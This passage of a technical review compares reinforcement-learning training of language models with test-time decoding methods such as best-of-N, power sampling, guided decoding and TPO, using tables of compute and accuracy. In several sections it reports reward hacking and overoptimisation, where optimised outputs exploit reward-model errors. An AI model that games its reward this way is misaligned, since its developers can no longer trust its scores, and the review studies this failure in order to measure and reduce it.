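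The average also combines two different cases. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, a person looking through eight base images found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, three base images were enough to match the trained model. On twenty prompts, the base policy failed in all 128 attempts but the trained model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the base policy succeeded on only half of these, so there is no useful exchange rate for the other ten.

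Bhatnagar's main comparisons use different models to pick images and to judge them. Best-of-N favours candidates that the picking model scores too highly, so judging with the same model would repeat its errors.

Judging with a different model did not fully solve this problem. One judge, a vision-language model from another family, passed 34.7% of the wrong images chosen by the best-of-16 picker but only 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. The other judge, which used an object detector much like the training reward, had the opposite bias. It passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the picker's correct images.

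On the same images, best-of-16 trailed the trained model by 10.8 percentage points according to the detector judge but led by 0.5 points according to the vision-language judge. People put it 5.5 points behind, and 6.5 points behind in a second check with new images. Either automatic judge alone would have been misleading, since the detector's gap was about twice the one people found and the vision-language judge showed almost no gap.

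### What does not carry over to text

The exchange rate between training and decoding compute may not hold for language models. Image generators have particular trouble with positions. The study also measured whether images matched their prompts, not whether people liked them or found them harmful.

Scoring an image added about 2% to the compute used to generate it, whereas a verifier that reasons in text can use far more compute than it took to generate the answer it checks. Every image took the same time to generate before and after training, but training a language model can make its answers several times longer or shorter, which changes *a* in the break-even formula.

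Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, come closest to an exchange rate for text. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on correct answers, and fitted the rule

N_base ≈ α · N_RL^β

If β is 1, each sample from the trained model is worth α base samples regardless of how many are drawn, but if β is below 1, this advantage shrinks as the number of samples grows. β was close to 1 for science questions and instruction following, and below 1 on one set of maths problems.

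The rule counts a question as solved if any sample is right, which again assumes a perfect method for picking the right sample. That assumption can reverse a result. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared answers with and without a chain of thought on olympiad problems, at the same token limit. Skipping the chain of thought more often produced at least one correct answer, but using one gave better results under all three practical methods of choosing an answer.

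### Snell and colleagues' comparison with pretraining

Researchers were studying the tradeoff between training and test-time compute before reasoning models appeared. The best-known study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), came out a month before the early version of o1. It examined whether a developer with a larger budget should pretrain a bigger model or use more compute per question with a small one.

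Let P be the small model's number of parameters, D_pre the number of pretraining tokens and D_inf the number of tokens it will generate for users. Pretraining then costs X = 6P·D_pre and answering costs Y = 2P·D_inf. A model with s times as many parameters, trained on the same data, multiplies both costs by s. If the small model instead multiplies its answering compute by k, the totals match when

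X + kY = s(X + Y)

k = s + 3(s − 1) · D_pre/D_inf

Snell and colleagues compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger. When the two models' total compute for pretraining and decoding is matched, the amount the small model can use on each question depends heavily on expected use. If the larger model will generate only 0.16 tokens for each pretraining token, the small model can use about 258 times its usual compute on each question. At a ratio of 0.79 it can use 63 times its usual compute, and at 22 only 16 times.

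The small model used this compute on competition maths problems either to search with a process reward model or, after being fine-tuned to do so, to revise its answers repeatedly. The team sorted the problems into five difficulty levels, based on how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best strategy for each level. Beam search helped on harder problems, but on easy ones it got worse with more compute, apparently because it exploited the reward model's mistakes. Revising one answer repeatedly worked best on easy problems, while hard ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing strategies by difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

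The small model with extra test-time compute generally outperformed the larger model on easy and intermediate problems, and sometimes on harder ones when query volume was low. The larger model tended to do better on hard problems or at high query volume. Search barely helped on the hardest level because the small model almost never produced a correct solution.

Several choices favoured the small model. The larger one gave a single answer without search. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the process reward model and to fine-tune the small model to revise. It also leaves out the 2,048 attempts used to estimate difficulty, about eight times the largest budget of 258, although Snell and colleagues note that a real system could reuse such attempts in its search.

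More importantly for alignment, the study compares decoding with pretraining. A model 14 times larger takes 14 times as much compute to pretrain and to run, whereas RLHF leaves the model's size unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show whether RLHF or reasoning training beats best-of-N. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach by choosing model size, training data and number of samples together. With repeated sampling, the best use of compute was a much smaller model trained on far more data than usual, though this analysis also assumes that the best sample is always picked.

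### Reasoning models spend on both sides

Snell and colleagues could treat training and test-time compute as alternatives. A reasoning model uses a lot of both, because it generates long rollouts throughout training and then writes a long chain of thought for every query, so T and a are both large in the break-even formula. If its answers are 12 times as long as those of an ordinary model of the same size, best-of-8 from the ordinary model can use less compute per query, even with a lightweight scorer included. In that case b − a is negative, so the training never saves compute overall and is worthwhile only if the answers are better.

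Training also changes how much a model gains from thinking longer. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, which already reasoned at length, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per rollout. On AIME, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 percentage points when both had 4,000 tokens, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both had 64,000. Rollouts that hit the limit without an answer earned no reward, so the model learned to be brief. With 64,000 tokens available, it used about 5,000 on average, compared with 27,000 for the original.

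Testing at only one of the limits would have produced a clear winner. Part of the trained model's lead at 4,000 tokens arose because the original model ran out of tokens before answering, and forcing it to answer raised its score by 8.9 points. Comparisons involving reasoning models therefore need several token budgets and should also test decoding on the trained model. In Bhatnagar's study, the picker that failed to bring the base policy up to the trained model's accuracy still raised the trained model's own accuracy from 68.0% to 77.8%.

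## Experiments on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming are good subjects for testing whether sampling can replace reinforcement learning, because a reward model's errors cannot affect the marking.

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write, which they call distribution sharpening. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) argues that, if so, sharpening the base model's distribution directly should give the same benefit without training.

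### How power sampling works

Their method, power sampling, aims at the base policy p raised to a power:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Z

Here α is greater than 1, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Karan and Du set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) point out in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that this distribution is the target of KL-regularised training with the reward β(α − 1) log p(y). In effect, answers are scored by their probability under the model, with no check on whether they are correct.

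Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens each token separately. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. The model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%, so overall accuracy is 71%. A low temperature (with α = 4) sharpens the first choice without taking into account where it leads, so guessing rises to about 84% and accuracy reaches only 74%. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete answers. The most likely complete answer is a plan followed by the right result, so planning rises to 55% and accuracy to 86%.

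Since Z is again out of reach, Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm replaces the old text y with the new text y′ with probability min(1, [p(y′)^α q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α q(y′ | y)]), where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current text is y.
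4. After ten such moves, the model writes the next block, and the moves begin again.

With enough moves, the samples follow the power distribution, but ten per block may be far too few.

The rewriting generates about NT²/4B tokens, for N moves per block, an answer of T tokens and blocks of B tokens. For the average answer of 679 tokens, Karan and Du estimate that this is 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their approximation is a little low. A fuller formula that includes the first draft, from *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026), gives about 12 times. The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the answer's length. With the same block size, an answer of 8,793 tokens, R1's average on competition problems, would take more than 100 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

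### Near parity with a trained model

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on maths problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.5%. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling raised accuracy from 49.8% to 70.6%, and GRPO raised it to 74.0%. Power sampling beat GRPO on these two models by 3.6 and 6.1 points respectively on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and trailed it by 1.0 and 3.6 points on GPQA.

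Low temperature alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 69.0% on MATH-500, about three quarters of power sampling's gain, with no extra compute. The HumanEval result is also weak evidence about training on code, because the trained models were trained only on maths. With a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling beat the trained version by nearly 60 points on HumanEval, but mainly because training had gone badly. It had barely improved the model's maths and had cut its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

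The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 671 tokens per answer, up from 600 before training. It had not learned to reason at length as R1 does, so nearly matching it does not mean matching a modern reasoning model.

The comparison matched neither inference compute nor training compute. Power sampling used roughly ten times as many tokens as the trained models, which gave one answer per problem, without selection. The scores don't account for the compute used to train those models. Karan and Du estimate that sampling takes about as much compute as one pass of training over the same number of problems, but sampling must be repeated for every query.

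### Faster versions

Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting by choosing one step at a time. For each possible next token v after the text s, they multiply p(v | s)^α by an estimate of how probable the continuations after v are. This estimate plays the same role as the soft value in reward-guided decoding. They calculate it from eight sampled continuations for each of eight candidates. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average time per MATH-500 problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes.

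Azizi and colleagues' Power-SMC writes 64 answers in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the power distribution. When a few answers hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops those with little weight. Power-SMC took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 10 to 43 times for Metropolis-Hastings. It saves waiting time but not necessarily computation, because writing 64 answers takes about five times as many tokens as Karan and Du's sampler needs for an answer of average length.

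The method in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips blocks where the model's uncertainty is low and starts rewrites near the most uncertain tokens. On HumanEval, a version that rewrites only the current block ran up to 12.6 times faster than Metropolis-Hastings in the same software. The version with the best maths score was 1.1 to 4.5 times faster on MATH-500. The paper reports the best of four threshold settings on each benchmark, which inflates the accuracy figures.

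The table shows percentages correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Majority vote among 16 | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| Power sampling, Karan and Du | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Power sampling, Ji and colleagues | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Power sampling, Azizi and colleagues | 76.1 | 64.0 | 33.3 |
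| Power sampling, Guo and colleagues | 75.8 | 62.2 | 42.4 |
| GRPO training, one sample | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Azizi and colleagues graded GPQA more strictly, which partly explains their low score there. On MATH-500, majority voting was the only untrained method that matched training, and it is older and simpler than any of the power samplers.

None of these papers counts training compute, but Ji and colleagues tried the same procedures on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model already trained with GRPO. Its MATH-500 score stayed at 49.2% with voting and rose to 50.2% with power sampling. Power sampling also raised its HumanEval score by 2.5 points and its GPQA score by 3.1 points. These results give some support to the performance claim that outer procedures add little after training. However, these procedures had no outside scorer, whereas o1's largest gain came with a learned scorer.

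### Sampling or selection?

Talwar and colleagues doubt that these methods sample from the power distribution. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 candidates, within 64 tokens the weight was concentrated on the equivalent of about eight of them. By the end, all 64 candidates came from six distinct openings. A cruder method, which periodically kept the most probable partial answers and copied them, reproduced most of the gains. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to match the power distribution much more closely, but the improvement was noisy and limited to certain models and tasks.

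Power sampling therefore seems to work mostly as best-of-N with early pruning, using the model's own probabilities as the scorer, though some versions may do more. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) describes a sampler that runs several chains and lets them exchange text. The sampler beat best-of-N and a longer single chain at the same token budget, with the largest gains over the single chain on AIME. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) still finds best-of-N a strong baseline. Such tests compare samplers at equal compute, but they don't compare sampling with training at equal compute.

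Sharpening can also make majority voting less accurate. Suppose a model has three correct solutions with probabilities of 15% each and one wrong solution with a probability of 25%. The correct answer wins a vote because its three solutions add up to 45%. Raising each probability to the fourth power makes the wrong solution about 2.6 times as likely as the three correct ones together. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling lowered the accuracy of an eight-answer vote in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points.

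### Harder problems

MATH-500 is easy by current standards, and the evidence for sampling is weaker on harder tests. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used one reinforcement learning algorithm with two rewards, correctness and the base policy's own likelihood. With 3-billion-parameter models on easier maths, power sampling was sometimes competitive with training for correctness. With a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME and HMMT, another hard school competition, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, and training for correctness did best.

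Training for likelihood was unstable. One model reached 63.5% on MATH-500 and then fell to 19.6%. Each added token multiplies an answer's probability by at most one, so the most probable answers tend to be short. That bias matters little when a solution takes a few lines, but it could be serious when a problem needs a long solution. Mittal and colleagues compared single answers and did not match compute.

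*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Karan and Du's sampler with GRPO-trained versions of the same base policies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with one answer per problem.

| Test and base policy | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.10 | 71.80 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
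| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 75.98 | 74.60 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15 | 46.80 | 49.65 | 59.27 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.00 | 16.67 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.58 | 13.33 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 20.83 | 23.33 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than ordinary sampling, about a fifth to a quarter of the gain from training. Karan and Du reported a much larger gain of 25 points, partly because their baseline was sampling at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' baseline used a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat.

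There was no consistent gain on AIME, and power sampling scored roughly 5 to 14 points below the methods that used the trained model. Some of this gap may be due to the sampler rather than the base policy. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often highly probable, so a method that favors probable text can produce more of it.

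Each method's final answer was limited to 8,192 tokens, but this limit did not cover the tokens generated along the way. Power sampling generates more than 40 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling to produce an answer of that length, according to Azizi and colleagues' formula. It therefore had the advantage in test-time compute but still scored lower than the trained model. This comparison excludes the compute used for training, and the trained model was tested without selection among multiple answers.

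### What training changed

Zhang and colleagues also built a hybrid decoder to find out where the trained model's advantage comes from. At each step, the base policy and the trained model receive the same text. If both assign the highest probability to the same next token, the decoder samples from the base policy as usual. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's choice.

The decoder took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. On 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy from 10.00% to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the trained model. It recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%.

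In one successful answer, after 404 and 405 had been added to get 809, the trained model supplied the word "Wait", which was followed by a question about whether anything had been counted twice. But forcing "Wait" by rule at places where the models often disagreed cut accuracy to 4.48%. In successful answers to problems that the base policy had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

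Making the base policy begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.23%. Using the base policy's own top choice at the later points of disagreement raised it to 14.74%. The rest of the gain required the trained model's choices.

These results suggest that training mostly teaches a model what to do at certain points, and that the base policy can do much of the reasoning in between. The phrase "a few decisions" in Zhang and colleagues' subtitle is a slight understatement. The hybrid answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so a 4% replacement rate means about 250 replacements per answer, and each one affects everything the base policy writes after it.

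The hybrid is a kind of guided decoding in which the trained model replaces the reward model. It shows that decoding can match training if the guide is good enough. However, this guide was itself trained with reinforcement learning, and the decoder runs both models at every token, so the hybrid saves neither training nor test-time compute.

### The pass@k dispute

Researchers also disagree about whether training lets a model solve problems that its base policy could not. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Yue, Chen and colleagues began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They argued that the base policy's samples already include the trained model's lines of reasoning, and that training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

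Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on AIME show the pattern:

| Attempts per problem | Base policy | Trained model | Hybrid decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26 | 19.77 | 18.98 |
| 4 | 20.79 | 29.61 | 29.74 |
| 16 | 31.02 | 39.41 | 41.69 |
| 64 | 43.29 | 51.85 | 54.73 |
| 256 | 61.64 | 61.40 | 67.50 |

The base policy catches up with the trained model at 256 attempts. About four base attempts match one from the trained model. Since the trained model's answers are twice as long, four base answers take only about twice as many tokens as one from the trained model.

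This assumes perfect selection. With a majority vote among 16 answers, the base policy averaged 16.7% over the four years of AIME, still below the trained model's 19.3% with one answer, even though the vote used eight times as many tokens. Voting raised the trained model to 25.8%, so selection still helped after training here, unlike with DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL.

A tie at 256 attempts is also weak evidence of equal ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a few correct answers could come from luck or faulty reasoning. The hybrid's 67.50% suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its pass@256 implies. The hybrid's lead is statistically clear over the trained model but not over the base policy.

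*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how training could make a model lose solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning only reweights answers the model already samples. If a small sample happens to favour a wrong approach, training may reinforce that approach until the model stops producing the right one.

Other researchers reply that training does add abilities, but averages hide them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts only after training, but a larger number stopped being solvable as training continued. Restricting the updates to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base policy's on hard benchmarks.

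Longer training is therefore not a simple remedy. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports the more hopeful view that reinforcement learning can find new solutions if the tasks are novel and training lasts long enough. It concludes that the outcome depends largely on how close the tasks are to the limit of what the base policy can do.

The model's earlier training matters too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a pretraining checkpoint, before the model was trained on worked solutions to the same questions. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a gain at 32 attempts may disappear with more attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the base policy was still well behind at 64 attempts and caught up only at higher counts.

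The usual pattern can reverse for agents that use tools. On one category of tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt, but the trained model led by 4 points with 64 attempts.

These studies generally compare methods at an equal number of attempts rather than equal compute. They don't count the compute used for training or for recognising a correct answer.

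### Training the search itself

Reinforcement learning can also improve repeated sampling without changing the model that writes the answers. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest up to ten ideas for a maths problem, such as drawing a tree diagram of the possible outcomes. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model then divided 128 attempts among the ideas. The smaller model's reward was the success rate of its best idea.

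Labiad and colleagues tested this on 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed in all of 128 earlier attempts. With 128 fresh attempts and no suggestions, it solved 19.0% of them. Suggestions from the untrained small model raised this to 28.9%, and those from the trained one to 39.2%. Suggestions meant for a different problem raised it only to 23.9%, so most of the benefit came from their relevance to the problem. The trained model's suggestions also helped Llama-3.3-70B, which it had never been paired with, raising its score from 26.2% to 34.3%.

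Test-time compute was almost equal, because writing the ideas took less than 0.3% as much compute as writing the 128 answers. The comparison leaves out training compute. Each time training used a problem, it needed 1,024 answers from the larger model and 1,024 calls to a judge. Labiad and colleagues did not test whether using that compute to train the larger model directly would have helped more.

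Even with the trained suggestions, a single attempt succeeded only 2.18% of the time, so the method also depends heavily on having a way to check answers.

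## Experiments on human preferences

A cover letter or a piece of advice has no single correct answer, so experiments on preferences need a judge. Researchers have used reward models, other language models and, less often, people. Some of the largest reported gains from decoding shrink when the judge or the scoring rule changes.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the quality of its answers falls. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human raters, because having people rate enough answers would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each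 smaller reward model, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves fit these formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Each method has its own values of a and b. In both formulas, a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. The best-of-N score peaks at d = a/(2b). The team chose the best-of-N formula after experiments with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to N = 60,000.

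PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because a model can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward. When they compared the methods at the same score from the smaller reward model, the curves looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between that score and the gold score, but peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N.

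On this evidence, training can get more out of a flawed reward model than selection can, if it stops at the right moment. The WebGPT team had found the opposite, with people preferring best-of-64 to reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning run may not have stopped at its peak. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which improved the gold score no more than stopping early did. Using a larger language model did not help either. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

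Newer work finds overoptimisation at sample sizes that people use in practice. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) sampled 1,024 answers per question from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model with no preference training. Choosing the answer with the highest reward (best-of-N) gave an average score of 53.5 across five benchmarks, while a majority vote, which ignores the reward model, gave 62.3. On competition maths, best-of-N scored 31.6 and voting 49.4. With a reward model trained specifically on grade-school maths, overoptimisation appeared later, but best-of-N still eventually got worse as the number of samples grew towards 4,096.

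Faria and Smith offer an explanation that fits the theory of the shared target. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, best-of-N behaves like the KL-regularised target with a β that shrinks as N grows. By their formula, β is about 0.52 standard deviations of the reward at N = 32 and 0.32 at N = 1,024. At N = 32, an answer that the reward model overrates by one standard deviation therefore gets about 7 times the weight it should, and at N = 1,024 it gets about 23 times. Their method, QAlign, fixes β in advance, so the target stays the same and extra samples bring QAlign closer to it. It works like Karan and Du's sampler, but keeps or rejects each rewrite based on the change in reward.

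*InfAlign* (2024) compared a helpfulness reward model's scores with the rank of each answer among 100 answers to the same prompt. For most of the ten prompts tested, the scores deviated from the ranks, and by different amounts, so a fixed β could put more pressure on some prompts than on others.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, report that reward hacking also occurs in decoding methods and that a simple remedy, limiting how high the reward can go, reduces it. But weak rewards can leave the output too close to the base policy, as the paper shows with a political question. The base policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and a user values these answers at 1 and 2. If the developer uses those values as the rewards, with β = 1, the target policy still gives the left-leaning answer 77% of the time. If the developer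 sets the rewards to 0 and 3 instead, the share of neutral answers rises from 23% to 69%, and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best bounded reward gives the maximum to answers above a threshold value and zero to those below it. The threshold equals the average value that the user ends up with. In practice they smooth the step, because a hard threshold makes tiny differences in score decisive. On average, GPT-4 rated answers from the shaped rewards better than or tied with those from each baseline more than 66% of the time.

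### Decoding against PPO and DPO

Several teams have directly compared decoding with preference training. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of critique and revision called TPO. The language model writes five answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The language model then explains why one beat the other, turns the explanation into suggestions, and writes five new answers. After two rounds of revision, TPO returns the highest-scoring of the 15 answers.

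*Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses a model already trained with DPO. At each step, it discards tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top one, then picks the remaining token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. The table compares these methods with the earlier ones.

| Method and base model | Trained rival | Judge | Result | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, OPT-1.3B | PPO | GPT-4 | Won or tied 72.3% | Higher than rival |
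| GenARM, LLaMA-7B | DPO | GPT-4 | Won 48.0%, lost 45.1% | About twice rival |
| QAlign, Tülu 3 8B | DPO with majority vote | Accuracy on five benchmarks | 67.1 against 65.6 | Roughly equal |
| TPO, Llama 3.1 70B | DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 33.0% against 32.3% | Many times rival |
| Alignment-aware decoding, Llama 3B | Same DPO model, greedy | People | Preferred 58.7% | About twice rival |

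None of these comparisons counts training compute in the result.

ARGS outscored PPO and DPO, but both were weak baselines. Khanov and colleagues report a diversity score that falls as a text repeats its own phrases. ARGS scored 0.322, PPO 0.247 and DPO 0.096, so the DPO model's output was very repetitive. Average reward was 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO, as measured by the same model that guided ARGS.

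Xu and colleagues later tested ARGS on a larger base model against a better DPO model, using 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS lost to DPO 70.7% of the time and won 24.4%. Two other guided decoding methods, Transfer-Q and CARDS, also lost. Only GenARM matched DPO. It won on about nine more prompts than DPO did, but that lead is well within what chance would produce, so it doesn't show that GenARM is better. Win-or-tie rates can make a method look better than it is because ties count in favor of both sides. GenARM won or tied 54.9% of the time against DPO, while DPO won or tied 52.0% of the time against GenARM.

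GenARM saves almost no compute compared with DPO in that experiment. Xu and colleagues trained GenARM's reward model and the DPO model, each with 7 billion parameters, for one epoch on the same data. GenARM then has to run two models to generate each token, while DPO runs only one.

The saving appears when the base policy is larger. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide Tulu2-70B and recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO gives a model of that size. By the usual estimates, training the small model takes about a tenth of the compute of training the large one, and running it alongside adds about 10% to the compute for each answer. GenARM also beat best-of-16 at every size they tested. This makes it a good option for a group that can run a 70-billion-parameter model but not train one.

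QAlign's comparison comes closest to matching compute at inference time. The DPO model generated 1,024 answers and took a vote among them, while QAlign ran for 1,024 steps. Each QAlign step rewrites about half an answer on average, but the 8-billion-parameter reward model must also process the new text, so the two methods use roughly equal compute. Leaving out the 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs of DPO training favours DPO, although QAlign's reward model needed training too.

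DPO with voting, however, scored slightly higher on three of the five benchmarks, including instruction following. QAlign's higher average comes from competition maths, where it scored 58.0 to DPO's 55.8, and from TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, where it scored 51.5 to 45.4. These benchmarks mostly reward correct answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about which answers people would rather read.

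Length explains much of TPO's apparent advantage over DPO. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's. TPO's raw win rate was 40.5% and DPO's was 23.1%, but TPO led by only 0.7 points on the length-controlled version, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. Because both methods used the same reward model, the comparison is a good test of whether to train the reward model's preferences into the weights or apply them at test time. After the correction for length, the choice made little difference to quality.

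TPO used its samples efficiently. GPT-4 rated its output, produced with 15 answers, above that of best-of-60 sampling in 57.5% of comparisons. But the method relies on a model that can improve its answers using its own critiques. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward fell from round to round.

Alignment-aware decoding has the strongest evidence from human raters. Forty raters made 502 judgments comparing it with four other methods, using answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. They preferred it to greedy decoding from the same DPO model 58.7% of the time. If about a quarter of the judgments concerned that pair, the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 67%. Automatic judges in the same setting also favored the method, but by a much larger margin. Its win rate was 76% with GPT-4 as the judge and 72% with a reward model.

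Alignment-aware decoding undoes the pull of the base policy that Wang and colleagues describe. In the cover-letter example, suppose each answer is a single token and DPO has reached the target with β = 1. Greedy decoding then returns B, the most likely answer at 38%, even though C has the highest reward. Alignment-aware decoding returns C because DPO raised C's probability by a factor of 3.4, from 10% to 34%, and B's by a factor of only 1.27, from 30% to 38%.

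This counts against the performance claim, at least for DPO, because a trained model still improved when its tokens were chosen differently. The gain also held for OLMo-2, an openly released family of models. GPT-4 rated the method's responses above those from greedy decoding of the DPO model 71.5% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. TPO likewise raised the length-controlled score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already had preference training, from 36.9% to 39.1%, and that of Mistral-Small from 45.7% to 53.4%. With PPO-trained models, alignment-aware decoding gave mixed results. None of these was a reasoning model, and such methods might add less to a model that already produces a long chain of thought.

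As with Constitutional AI, the decoding procedure was also used to produce training examples. Starting from a tenth of the preference data, two rounds of DPO on the decoder's improved answers nearly closed the gap with a model trained on all the data.

### TPO's break-even point

Li and colleagues estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter DPO model took 72,840 PFLOPs (a PFLOP here is 10¹⁵ operations) and that TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query. They describe the second figure as less than 0.01% of the first. It is 0.013%, and in any case a service pays it again for every query. Dividing one by the other gives

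72,840 / 9.3 ≈ 7,832 queries

The DPO model also uses compute to answer those queries. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 0.29 PFLOPs to write 2,048 tokens, so the difference per query is about 9.0 PFLOPs and the break-even point moves to around 8,100 queries.

The training figure may also be too low, because it appears to cover only the training run and not the sampling of five answers per prompt from the base policy to build DPO's preference pairs. If all the answers to the 64,000 prompts reached 2,048 tokens, generating them would take roughly another 92,000 PFLOPs and raise the break-even point to about 18,000 queries. Real answers are shorter, but TPO's own estimate also overstates length by assuming a context of 4,096 tokens throughout.

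Either number is tiny for a popular chatbot, which would recover the compute spent on DPO almost at once, but large for a research group with a few hundred test prompts. The count also restarts whenever the objective changes, so a company that revised its reward model every week and answered 2,000 queries a week would use less compute with TPO, even after years of service.

### What R1's training stages did for preferences

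The goal claim is that reasoning models also give people the kind of answers that inference-time alignment aimed for. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores from several points in the model's development, so we can see where its appeal to judges came from. R1-Zero is a separate model from the same base, and the other rows follow the stages of R1's training. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

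| Model | Training added | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
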